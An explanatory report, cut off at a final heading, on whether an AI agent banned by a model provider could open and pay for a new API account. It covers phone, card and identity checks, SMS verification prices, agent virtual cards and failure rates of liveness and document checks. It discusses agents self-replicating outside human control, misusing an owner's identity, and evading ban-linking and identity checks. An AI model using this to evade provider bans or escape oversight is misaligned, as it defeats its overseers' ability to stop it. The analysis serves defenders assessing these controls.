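# Could an AI agent open and pay for its own model API account?

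## What a banned agent would need in order to return

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next step, carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and repeats this until the task ends. Most capable agents use a model that runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The agent reaches the model over the internet through a model API, a paid service that takes requests from software and returns the model's output. The company charges an account for each request and can close that account. How well closing it would stop an agent acting without its owner depends on how hard it would be for the agent to open and fund another.

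*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which proposes a method for tracing agents to the people who run them, treats hosted models as the default for capable agents. Operators, including malicious ones, use them to avoid the expense and engineering of running a model themselves and to get immediate access to the strongest models. Even when anyone can download a model, agents often use it through firms such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, where each call also belongs to an account. An agent that has no copy of its model is API-dependent, meaning that it stops working when it can no longer reach a model API.

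### Requests, keys and credit

A request is a short piece of structured text. In the simplest example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the customer's software names one of Anthropic's Claude models, limits the length of the reply and sends a two-word greeting. The API returns a greeting and the number of tokens to charge for, 12 in and 6 out. A token is a fragment of text about the size of a short word. When the customer is running an agent, the reply may instead contain a call to a tool, such as a web search. The agent's software runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends a new request.

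By default the API keeps nothing between requests, so the customer's software stores the history and sends all of it every time. (Anthropic is testing a feature that stores the conversation on its side, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. It also sells a ready-made agent system that runs on infrastructure it manages, which would put more of the agent under the provider's control.) Resending makes long tasks expensive. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the history reaches 100,000 tokens after a hundred steps, but the software has sent 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million, in total. Discounts for repeated text and trimming old history lower the bill, but an agent that works all day is still a heavy user.

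Each request also carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares it to a credit card number, because anyone who obtains it can run up charges in the holder's name. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends giving keys an expiry date and replacing them on a schedule, and Anthropic automatically deactivates any Claude key that the code-hosting site GitHub finds in public code. A customer who loses a key can make another, but one who loses the account loses all its keys and the ability to make more.

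Most customers pay in advance. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* sets a minimum purchase of $5. Requests return a billing error once the balance runs out, though the cutoff can lag slightly, and OpenAI deducts any overrun from the next purchase. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* describes a similar arrangement, and both companies offer automatic top-ups from a stored payment method. Neither ordinarily refunds purchased credit. OpenAI may refund unused credit if it restricted an account by mistake, so a customer it bans correctly should expect to lose the balance.

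An API-dependent agent can therefore stop because it runs out of money or because the provider cuts off its access. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that apply while a model is in use, Anthropic's Safeguards Team can throttle, suspend or terminate an organisation's access for breaking Anthropic's usage policy. As of May 2026, the survey found no exhaustive list of the criteria and no documented appeal process.

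### What a closed account leaves behind

OpenClaw, an open-source framework that spread quickly in early 2026, makes it easy to see which parts of an agent a ban reaches. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes agents built with it as persistent agents that run for long periods, keep a memory between sessions, use tools, and exchange messages with their owners over apps such as WhatsApp and Slack.

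OpenClaw agents differ from one another mostly in the contents of a folder of text files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists files for operating instructions, persona and tone, the agent's name, the owner's preferences and long-term memory, along with a log for each day. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents a set-up in which each agent connects to a model API and OpenClaw inserts the contents of the main files into the model's input on every turn. Because the persona and memories reach the model as text, another model could read them too.

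Keys and logins are stored outside that folder. OpenClaw's developers recommend backing up the folder to a private repository and keeping secrets out of it. To change machines, an owner copies the folder across and points the new installation to it. A ban voids the credentials but leaves the instructions, persona and memory on the disk, where they can be used again with a valid key.

They cannot obtain that key by themselves, however. Once the account closes, the agent's software may keep running, but it has no model to choose the many steps needed to fill in a sign-up form. An agent with a single account would have to prepare the replacement before the ban, or someone would have to restart it afterwards. Closing one account does not stop an agent that has another source of model access. OpenClaw's *Model failover* explains that owners can configure several keys and several providers, and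 that the software can move to the next when one fails.

### The case for treating model access as the bottleneck

In March 2026 a writer using the name eggsyntax published *Personality Self-Replicators* on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. The post concerns agents that copy themselves to new servers and run there outside human control. Most earlier discussion of self-copying AI had dealt with models that steal their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eggsyntax pointed out that an agent of the OpenClaw type need not do that. (The author later credited the idea to RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, which includes an "API only" case.)

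By one estimate, the files that make an OpenClaw agent unique come to about 50 KB, and anyone can download the rest of the software. Even with a generous 1 MB for accumulated notes, the upload would take about a second on a slow home connection. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fill about 1 TB, a million times as much.

Eggsyntax gives a harmless example of how an agent could copy itself. Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login to create a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its files across and starts the second agent. Alice's account covers the server. Eggsyntax doesn't say who pays for the second agent's model, an expense that would recur for as long as the copy ran.

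The post divides the work of getting a copy running into a technical part, which Eggsyntax calls trivial, and a financial part. Free hosting exists, and some owners have given their agent a card number or left a browser logged in to a payment service, but over time the agent would probably have to raise money. Eggsyntax writes that hosting companies could shut such an agent down by switching off the server, model providers by refusing to serve it, financial firms by cutting off its funds, and defenders by exploiting security flaws in its framework. Eggsyntax also suggests that financial firms consider when to apply stricter know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish that a customer is a particular real person or company.

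According to eggsyntax, model providers hold the strongest of these positions. In the comments under *Personality Self-Replicators*, eggsyntax expected little harm from a first wave. A major reason was that only a few companies sold models good enough for long tasks, which made those companies a very powerful point of intervention. The post itself is more cautious, because an agent can switch models and providers or disguise its requests. The comment's premise has also weakened since March 2026. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now outperform the closed models that eggsyntax had in mind, although the leading closed models remain ahead.

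Some readers thought the threat was more remote than the author did. One, who was running an OpenClaw agent for research, objected that a useful agent needed an expensive frontier model (Claude Opus 4.6 at the time), and doubted that cryptocurrency scams and dubious resellers of model access could sustain many such agents. The same reader found that the agent was passive and tended to ask permission before acting, which bears on an agent's willingness to try rather than its ability.

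Another reader's estimate suggests that cost would be less of an obstacle. With one unit of the cryptocurrency ether, an agent could buy about 500 million tokens of model use for a single copy, or 5 million each for a hundred copies. The reader thought 5 million was probably enough to start with, because no model can take in that much text at once. That reasoning is too generous, because the account pays for every token used over a whole task, and the hundred-step example above uses 5 million before any discount. Still, cost would mainly limit how long an agent could keep going. The first purchase of credit is $5, which would hardly prevent it from opening an account.

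The objection about bot detection concerns whether an agent could open an account at all. A reader wrote that almost every agent they had used failed reCAPTCHA v2, a common test for telling people from programs, unless it had outside help, and that agents would meet many such obstacles when registering for cloud services and obtaining API keys. This is one person's experience with the agents of early 2026, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the post gives no evidence for its own view, stated in a footnote, that signing up for a hosting service is a trivial technical step. Eggsyntax, who wrote the post, replied that it already dealt with most of the reader's points, and discussed at some length whether such agents would copy themselves spontaneously or because a person had prompted them to, but did not address bot detection. The post also recommends testing whether an agent can set up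 a hosting account, fund it and get itself running there, which would be unnecessary if the step were trivial.

### Anchors and the three meanings of "itself"

If a provider asked for nothing but an email address and $5, a banned agent would lose its remaining credit but could open a new account in a few minutes. A ban is more effective when the provider ties the account to an anchor, which is something outside the account that is harder to replace, such as a phone number, a bank card or an identity document. The provider can then refuse the same number or card the next time. Providers differ in which anchors they ask for and when, but the agent always has to get an anchor from somewhere, and it matters whose it is. Opening an account "itself" can mean any of three things for an agent.

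In the strict sense, an agent that opens its own account uses only its own resources and no human's identity. It can pay from a cryptocurrency wallet, which software can generate without giving anyone's name, if the seller accepts cryptocurrency. But it has no face or passport to show if the seller asks for identification.

The agent may also use a person's identity with that person's permission, as in the case of Alice and BobClaw. The person doesn't have to be the agent's owner, since eggsyntax expects that some people would help an agent for money, because it persuaded them, or out of misguided ideology. The provider can then ban that person along with the account.

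The remaining possibility is that the agent uses someone's identity without permission. This includes using stolen cards or documents, or using the owner's card to buy something the owner never approved. BobClaw would have been doing this if it had made the same copy with the same login but without Alice's instruction. The victim may notice, however, and when a payer disputes a payment, OpenAI removes the same amount of credit from the account.

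Evidence for one meaning does not apply to the others. For example, an agent that completes a sign-up form with its owner's phone number has shown that it can fill in the form, but not that it could get a number of its own.

### Four measures of an anchor's strength

Anchors also differ in how much they hinder a return, and a single price does not capture the difference.

| Measure | What it covers | Example |
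|---|---|---|
| Money | The price of a new anchor, plus any credit lost with the old account | The smallest purchase of OpenAI credit is $5 |
| Delay | The time until the new account can do what the old one did | OpenAI caps an account's balance according to its history of use and payment |
| Scarcity | How many such anchors one actor can get at any price | A person can hold several bank cards but has one face |
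| Linking | The chance that the provider connects the new account with the banned one | Both accounts use the same card |

An anchor can be strong on one measure and worthless on another. A new cryptocurrency wallet is free and takes seconds to make, and anyone can make as many as they like, but a wallet with two years of transactions takes at least two years to build.

A returning agent brings its files along, which could help a provider link it to the banned account. OpenClaw sends the persona and the instructions with every turn, so a provider that kept the old requests could compare them with new traffic. A provider that has just banned an account knows what text to look for, so its task is narrower than finding unknown agents in general traffic. Eggsyntax doubted that the broader task would be easy, because providers together handle tens of trillions of tokens a day and an agent could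 try to blend in. The files are also easy to alter, which could make a returning agent harder to recognise.

The effect of each measure also depends on the others. Suppose each replacement costs $20 in anchors and forfeited credit. If the provider takes a month to find and close each new account, staying online adds about 67 cents a day to the price of the model, but if it takes an hour, staying online adds $480 a day. If a new account needs a week before it can do the old one's work, a provider that closes each one within a day keeps the agent from resuming that work, however cheap the anchor was.

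## Phone numbers and bank cards at sign-up

A new customer of OpenAI's API needs an email address, a mobile phone number and a bank card. Anyone can get another email address for free, so the phone number and card are the main details that tie the account to a particular person. OpenAI asks for them at different points in the sign-up.

### From an email address to a first paid request

According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, a customer can usually open an account without giving a phone number, but OpenAI asks for one when the customer creates the account's first API key. It sends a verification code by SMS, or by WhatsApp in twelve countries including India, Nigeria and Ukraine. OpenAI refuses landlines, premium-rate numbers and VoIP numbers, which work over the internet and need no SIM card, because it associates them with more fraud. Later keys on the same account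 don't require a code.

One phone number can verify at most three accounts, and OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number* allows no exceptions. If a person deletes a ChatGPT consumer account, OpenAI removes the number from its system after 30 days, and the person can sign up with it again. This does not apply if OpenAI had disabled the account for a violation, so the company can keep a banned customer's number and compare it with later sign-ups. OpenAI does not say whether a banned customer could still use the number's remaining verifications.

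Next the customer adds a card. OpenAI may then place a temporary $5 hold, which reserves money on the card without taking it, and reverse it within seven days (*Understanding a temporary $5 API authorization hold*). The hold is separate from the first purchase of credit, for which OpenAI suggests $10 but accepts $5. A customer who buys the minimum $5 of credit may therefore need about $10 available on the card.

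OpenAI's *Why was my credit card declined?* says that API credit must be bought with a standard credit or debit card, not a prepaid one. The bank that issued the card must be in a country or region where OpenAI sells its services. The bank may also require 3D Secure, a step in which the cardholder approves an online payment with a one-time code or in the bank's app. Once the payment succeeds, the credit can take a few minutes to appear. Someone with a suitable phone and card could go from sign-up to a paid request in one sitting.

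### How Anthropic's rules differ

According to Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API?*, Anthropic sells API access through the Claude Console, a website where customers create keys and set up billing. Console accounts have no password of their own. Anthropic's *Log in to your Console account* describes logging in with an emailed link or code, so for most customers, anyone who controls the inbox can also control the account.

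Anthropic asks new users of its chat product for a phone number earlier than OpenAI does. According to Anthropic's article *Verify your phone number*, every new user must provide a code before the account opens, and the number must come from a country or region that Anthropic supports. Anthropic refuses VoIP numbers and landlines and allows at most three accounts per number. A customer who reaches that limit can log in to one of the three accounts and ask support to unlink the number. The article describes signing up to chat with Claude and does not mention the Console, so it is unclear whether someone who wants only the API has to give a number.

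Anthropic's guidance on prepaid cards looks contradictory because it covers several products. An older article, *What payment methods can I use?*, listed credit, debit and prepaid cards as accepted. Anthropic filed it under *Team Plan Billing*, a set of articles about a subscription for groups of users, although it reads like a general rule. That plan still takes prepaid cards, according to *Team plan billing FAQs*, but individual subscriptions bought on the web take only credit or debit cards, according to *Paid plan billing FAQs*.

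The rule that now comes closest to covering the API is in Anthropic's *Why was my card declined?* (2026). It accepts credit and debit cards "for all purchases" and does not mention prepaid cards. Anthropic's instructions for buying API credit do not restrict the type of card either. So OpenAI explicitly refuses prepaid cards for API credit, while Anthropic has published neither a refusal nor a promise to accept them. (The Team plan includes some monthly API credit, so Anthropic does take prepaid money for API use in that indirect form.)

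In other respects the two companies treat cards alike. Anthropic wants the billing address to be in the card's country of origin, and that country to be on its supported list. The customer must also complete 3D Secure if the transaction requires it. Some Claude users are also asked to verify their payment method when they log in. They can dismiss the request for 24 hours at a time, according to Anthropic's *Why am I being asked to verify my payment method?* (2026).

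### What a phone code establishes

A correct code shows only that whoever is signing up could read messages sent to that number at that moment, not whose number it is or who will hold it a week later. Neither company describes a routine second check, so someone who borrows a phone for a minute can pass. An agent that reads its owner's messages could also pass, but it would be using the owner's identity, with or without permission, and the owner's number can be used for only three accounts.

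An SMS check requires control of a phone number only for a moment, so people also sell temporary access to numbers. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, a public index of this market, records the daily price of an SMS verification for a fake account. The University of Cambridge introduced it in December 2025 in *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The index covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the accompanying paper in *Science*.

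To build the index, the researchers identified seventeen vendors and kept the ten with the most web traffic. They calculate prices from four of these at a time and hold the others in reserve. They also record how many verifications each vendor lists as available. The index therefore measures asking prices and advertised availability, not how many verifications buyers successfully use.

Over the year to July 2025, the average price across platforms was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, compared with $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The University of Cambridge researchers attribute the high Japanese and Australian prices to SIM card costs and rules requiring photo ID. Averages by platform ranged from $0.08 for Meta and Shopify to $1.02 for WhatsApp, with Telegram at $0.89. The university's summary doesn't include prices for OpenAI or Anthropic,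 so these figures indicate only the general price level.

A listed price also understates the cost, because many verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers often carry data showing that they belong to a business messaging service, and many platforms block them. A number on an ordinary SIM card is much harder to tell from a consumer's. This supports OpenAI's and Anthropic's refusal of VoIP numbers. But if a buyer paid the average US price for every attempt, a working verification would cost about $1.24 at the lower success rate and $0.29 at the higher one, both well below the $5 that OpenAI requires for a first credit purchase.

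Limiting each number to three accounts has a similarly modest effect on bulk prices. *Identity Amortization* examines how the cost of a fake account falls when several accounts share one resource.

The worked example in *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses older prices that Thomas and colleagues published for Google accounts: 14 cents for a single verification code, or 14 to 42 cents for a SIM card. It assumes that one SIM card can serve five accounts, because Thomas and colleagues found that 58% of abusive accounts were in groups of five or more that shared a phone. At the higher SIM price, five accounts would cost 8.4 cents each. If a SIM card could serve only three accounts, each would cost 14 cents, the same as a single code. At the lower SIM price, three accounts would still cost less than 5 cents each.

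A number that has reached one provider's limit can still be used on other platforms. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, said that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, and that vendors recover its cost on the popular ones and profit from the rest. The limit matters far more to an agent that has only its owner's number. If the owner's original account used one of the three verifications, the agent has at most two left.

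Strict rules in one country don't necessarily raise the price of an account that works anywhere. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, where other users can see an account's number and its country. The University of Cambridge researchers found no such link between elections and prices for platforms such as Facebook, where an account registered in one country can be used in another without most users noticing. An API account is more like a Facebook account, because other people never see its number. Expensive Japanese numbers would protect a provider only if it required them from Japanese customers, or at least checked that the number's country matched the account's other details.

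### What a bank card establishes

A bank card is better evidence of who is behind an account than a phone number, because a bank has normally checked its customer's identity. Chase asks sole proprietors for two forms of identification, at least one of them a primary or government-issued document (*Get ready to open your business checking account*). For companies, US banks must identify and verify anyone who owns or controls 25% or more of the business, as Arvanaghi (2026) explains in *Business Banking Account for an LLC*. Arvanaghi runs Meow, a financial technology company that offers accounts through partner banks.

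A model provider that takes a card payment relies on this KYC check but doesn't carry it out, and it learns little about the result. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell customers that banks don't give them detailed reasons for declined payments. A successful payment shows that the issuer was willing to honour the card, but not that the cardholder typed in the number.

3D Secure narrows that gap, because the bank contacts the cardholder during the payment. This would stop a thief who has only the card number, but an agent that can read its owner's text messages might still get through, since the bank can text the one-time code to the owner's phone. Banks also don't require this step for every transaction.

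Cards are harder to replace in quantity than phone numbers. The Cambridge figures put phone codes at a few cents each, but someone who runs out of banks willing to issue another card cannot buy more at that price. Both companies limit how many accounts can use one phone number, but neither company's billing guidance sets a limit on how many accounts one card can fund.

Prepaid cards weaken the link between an API account and a bank customer, because a buyer can often get one without opening a bank account. OpenAI doesn't explain why it refuses them, but Together AI, which also sells model access, says in *Why did my payment get declined?* that it accepts only credit or debit cards linked to a bank account and declines prepaid ones. It also warns that virtual cards often fail.

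### Virtual cards for agents

A virtual card is a card number with no physical card, and it draws on an existing account. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* reports Immad Akhund, chief executive of the business-banking firm Mercury, as saying that people were giving virtual cards to agents before any company designed one for that purpose. Several firms now sell cards meant for agents, which differ in how much a person still has to do.

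Mercury's *Agent cards* describes debit and credit cards whose number, expiry date and security code an agent can retrieve and enter at a checkout by itself, and lists API usage among their purposes. Only a person can create an agent card, raise its limit or unfreeze it, and the company that owns the account is responsible for what the agent buys. If a model provider blocked the card, the agent would have to ask a person for another. OpenAI's rules don't mention virtual cards, so it is unclear whether OpenAI treats them as standard debit and credit cards.

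Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a wallet from Stripe, a payments company, that gives an agent a single-use card or a payment token, drawing on cards the person already holds. The agent explains what it wants to buy, and the person must approve each purchase before the agent gets the card. Stripe plans to let people set limits within which agents could spend without asking. Its separate product for businesses, *Issuing for agents*, already allows that. A firm can give each agent its own card, restrict the card to certain kinds of merchant, and have software approve or decline each payment as it happens. Firms with the right permissions can also have an agent create the cards.

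Meow goes further and lets an agent open the bank account too. Crawford's *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (2026) lists the KYC check among the tasks an agent can complete, and The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* (2026) reports that no human was needed to initiate any action. Arvanaghi explains more precisely that the agent fills in the application and sends a link to the human owner, who must provide a Social Security number, a driver's licence and a selfie, which takes about five minutes.

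Meow's *Corporate Cards for AI Agents* (2026) confirms that the agent can issue cards on the account after that check. By default a person must approve the agent's spending, but the owner can drop that requirement. Five minutes of one person's time could then be enough for the agent to issue a long series of cards, and it would not need to go back to the owner each time a provider blocked one.

New card numbers also make it harder to link accounts to the same customer. Anthropic's directory of add-ons lists *Privacy.com*, which lets Claude create single-use cards under a person's account with the card service of that name. A provider that recognises returning customers only by card number would treat each new card as a new customer, unless the card's issuer or the payment processor told it more. The issuer would still know whose account paid. All of these products require a person or company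 to have an account, so none gives an agent a card that is strictly its own.

### Spending limits on a new account

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit how much a new customer can use, which could delay a banned agent's return to full activity even after it had a working number and card. The table combines the current limits from their *Rate limits* pages.

| Provider and tier | How a customer reaches it | Monthly limit |
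|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 in total credit purchases | $500 |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 in total credit purchases | $5,000 |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 in total credit purchases | $200,000 |
| Anthropic Evaluation | Possible starting point for new or little-used accounts | Not published, but below the standard limits |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 |
| Anthropic Build | Usage history and account standing | $1,000 |
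| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and account standing | $200,000 |

OpenAI's lowest paid tier would hardly slow down a single agent. It allows 1 million tokens a minute on models including Astra, so an agent could use the 5 million tokens in a hundred-step task in about five minutes. Some models have separate access requirements that spending more would not meet. A low cap on both the account's balance and its automatic top-ups would force a new customer to buy credit more often, but would not by itself reduce the total they buy.

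OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their tiers in opposite directions. Reaching OpenAI's second tier used to take $50 in payments and at least seven days from the first one, according to a user of its developer forum in *Using limit / monthy limit*. The current thresholds are based only on payments. In October 2025, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Rate limits* required credit purchases of $5, $40, $200 and $400 for four successive levels. Now no deposit or purchase moves a customer up, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*.

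OpenAI's approach is easier for an agent with money. The agent could buy $500 of credit to reach the highest tier and then spend it on the model, losing only the unspent credit at the next ban. At Anthropic, the same agent might have to begin in the Evaluation tier, which Anthropic describes as part of its defence against fraud and abuse. The limits rise automatically as the account builds a history, and a customer can request an increase after reaching half of the current limits. Anthropic doesn't publish how long this usually takes, so the delay could be anything from a minor nuisance to the main obstacle to starting again.

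## Identity documents and selfies at OpenAI and Anthropic

Even with a working phone number and bank card, OpenAI's customers must prove who they are before they can use some API models and features. They typically do this by photographing an identity document and, if asked, taking a selfie. Anthropic has asked some of its customers for the same since April 2026. An agent could fill in the forms, but it would need a person to supply the document and any selfie.

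### From one organisation every 90 days to one in total

OpenAI introduced the check in April 2025 as Verified Organization status. An organisation here is the account that holds API keys and is billed for their use, and a single developer can have one. Under the original terms, reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025), the customer needed a government-issued ID from a country that OpenAI's API supported, each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations would not be eligible. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies. Gülen suggested that OpenAI might also want to prevent the theft of its technology, after an investigation involving a group linked with the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

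Under those terms, one passport could verify about four organisations a year. If OpenAI banned one of them and did nothing else to recognise its owner, the same passport could verify another within 90 days.

According to OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification*, as of October 2026 a person can verify only one account or organisation, and the rule gives no waiting period after which they could verify another. OpenAI may block the access of anyone who tries. It describes no way to transfer a verification, so on the wording of the rule, a customer whose verified account is banned could not verify a new one.

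A customer who fails OpenAI's check loses much less, because OpenAI lets anyone it does not approve keep their existing access. The check restricts only certain models and features. In the launch announcement, which a developer quoted in a forum thread called *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, OpenAI presented verification as a way to unlock its most advanced models. A banned agent that got past the phone and card checks could therefore still use every model that does not require verification, although a weaker model might carry out the agent's instructions less well. OpenAI's help page does not list the models that require verification, so it is hard to judge how much an agent would lose.

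Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, similarly called the check a "baby step" in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025). She warned that controlling who gets access to the API could give a false sense of security.

According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company also occasionally asks users for a government ID to confirm that they are eligible to use its services at all, and makes no exceptions. A replacement account could therefore be asked for ID even if it never used a restricted model.

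### Anthropic's checks and the API

Anthropic was the first major chatbot company to ask users for ID and selfies, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says a request can appear when a customer tries to use certain capabilities, which Anthropic does not name, or as part of routine integrity checks and other safety and compliance measures.

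According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Anthropic's spokesperson Michael Aciman told reporters in June 2026 that the requirement applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. If that is how Anthropic mostly uses the check, a replacement account could work without facing it until the account's behaviour attracted attention.

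Both companies require an original, physical, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence. They don't accept photocopies, scans, screenshots, digital licences, student cards, bank cards or temporary paper IDs. Anthropic allows several attempts, then offers a form for contacting its staff. OpenAI does not override results manually and offers retries or appeals only in some cases.

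Anthropic's contractor, Persona, collects and stores the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but keeps no copies of the images. OpenAI has used Persona too, according to a customer's forum post, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*. A ban at one company does not necessarily apply at the other, even if both use Persona. Anthropic says it shares identity data only with its fraud-prevention partners or when the law requires it. It also publishes no equivalent of OpenAI's limit of one account per person.

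It is less clear than some reports suggested whether the checks apply to API customers. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* says the policy was published on 8 June 2026, a month before it took effect. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the changes, including a new section on verification data, apply only to the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max) and not to the Claude Developer Platform, where Anthropic sells the API. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* also reported that the policy did not cover business customers.

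But the policy governs how Anthropic handles consumers' data, and Anthropic has not promised to exempt API customers from identity checks. By August 2026 its help page also described business verification. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person acting for it shows an ID and may have to take a selfie. Anthropic does not say which products this covers. According to Anthropic's *I created a Claude Console organization*, a customer starts using the API by describing the organisation and its intended use, entering payment details and buying credit. These steps do not include an identity check, so a new customer can apparently begin without an ID, though Anthropic could ask for one later.

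### How a remote identity check works

A remote identity check usually combines three tests. The document test examines a picture of the ID for the features of a genuine document and for signs of alteration. Face matching compares the photo on the ID with the selfie. A liveness check tests whether the selfie comes from a living person in front of the camera, either by having the person do something, such as turn their head (an active check), or by analysing the image alone (a passive check).

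*Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, explains that a face-matching system converts each face image into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures the face's distinguishing features, and calculates how similar two embeddings are. If the similarity is above a threshold, the system accepts the pair as one person. A higher threshold lets fewer impostors through but turns away more genuine customers. The industry standard that the paper cites allows at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons between different people, and recommends refusing fewer than 5% of genuine matches. The best systems refuse under 1% at that false-match rate.

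*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes a system that accepts an applicant only if the faces match and the liveness check succeeds. Both tests are needed because a photograph of the document's owner might pass the face match, and any living person would pass the liveness check.

These checks apply only at the moment of verification, so a person who passes can hand the account to an agent right afterwards, as the owner of a Meow bank account can. The check ties the account to a person whom the provider can refuse next time, but it does not establish who or what sends the requests.

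### Why one account per person is stricter than a fee

If a provider charges $10 for each new account, anyone with $10,000 can open 1,000 accounts, and the provider has to raise the price for every honest customer to stop them. Under a rule of one account per person, a buyer needs a second person to get a second account, no matter how much they spend. An operator would need 24,000 people to run 24,000 accounts, the number in one fraud against Anthropic. The identity check takes an honest customer who wants a single account a few minutes.

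The rule also removes the saving from sharing a phone number across accounts, because each person can verify only one OpenAI account. An operator could still pay people to verify accounts, but would have to find a new person for each one, which takes time, and any of them might report the request.

For an agent with one owner, the limit could take effect immediately. If the owner had already verified the account that OpenAI banned, the agent could not use the owner's identity to verify the next account, even with permission. It would need someone else's.

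Enforcing the rule is harder than matching a selfie to an ID, because the provider has to recognise a person it has seen before. OpenAI does not disclose how it does this. At a rate of one false match in 10,000 comparisons, searching for a new applicant among a million earlier customers by face alone would produce about 100 false matches. The provider would need to set a much stricter threshold or combine the face with other details. OpenAI requires the ID to show a full name and date of birth, which normally stay the same when a person renews a document or uses a different one.

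The scarcity also depends on whether the document check catches forged IDs. If it accepts them, there is no natural limit on the number of invented people who can pass.

### How often the tests fail

The most useful independent evidence comes from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which tested commercial systems at a facility in Maryland in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. It set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each measure. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 1,632 volunteers took part in the face-matching stage, using ordinary smartphones. The tests ran from July 2025 to January 2026 and used more than 2,000 IDs from 24 US states, according to *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), a webinar by Microblink, one of the vendors. A DHS investigations laboratory helped supply the fake IDs.

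The table draws on three reports by the trade publication Biometric Update: *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* and *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

| Test | Systems | Systems that met the minimum standard | Result of a leading system |
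|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 7 | 1 for both fakes accepted and genuine IDs refused | Met the stricter goal for fakes accepted |
| Face matching | 16 | 10 on every measure | Under 0.01% false matches, under 0.08% genuine matches refused |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3 for attacks missed | 3.3% of attacks missed, 4.8% of genuine users refused |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 for attacks missed | 1.7% of attacks missed, under 0.5% of genuine users refused |

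The systems were weakest at checking documents. One refused only 0.6% of genuine IDs but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another refused more than 97% of genuine IDs and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.

Face matching did much better, but the results depended heavily on who the impostor was. When DHS compared demographically similar people, the median system's false-match rate rose elevenfold, and only seven of the 16 systems kept their rates acceptably low. This increase matters most when someone chooses whose identity to misuse.

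Allowing repeated attempts also makes even a good liveness check easier to defeat. If a check misses 1.7% of attacks and a provider allows 40 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%. Limiting retries is a substantial part of the protection, so OpenAI's strict limits serve a purpose even though they frustrate customers.

DHS withheld the vendors' names, so the results show how much the market varies but not where Persona falls within it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages don't list error rates for their own checks.

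### AI-made faces and documents

Liveness checks now also have to deal with software that replaces a person's face during live video. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested their own system in 108 sessions with six volunteers, who appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and used a live AI face swap in the other 72. The system accepted two of the 72 face-swap sessions (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine ones (11.1%).

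Two successes in 72 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to nearly 10%, and the small number of volunteers adds uncertainty. Firc and colleagues also left out sessions that ran out of time, so the figures describe only completed ones. The result is still encouraging for defenders, because the system's detectors had not been trained on these face-swap tools. In exchange, the system refused one genuine session in nine, a rate no large provider could easily accept.

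The evidence on documents is less reassuring. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) examined the output of several open-source image models by hand. The models reproduced the layout, colours and general design of an ID, but not the physical features that distinguish a genuine one. The main risk it identified is that a remote check may never inspect those features. OpenAI and Anthropic require a physical document, which helps, but the system still checks a picture of it.

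*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a shift from physical forgeries to AI-assisted alteration and wholly AI-made documents. It also identifies a gap between detectors' scores on research benchmarks and their performance in use. Both works give reason to doubt that the document test will improve by itself, but neither measured how often AI-made documents pass a model provider's checks, so they don't show how often an agent would succeed.

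### Customers who fail and customers who object

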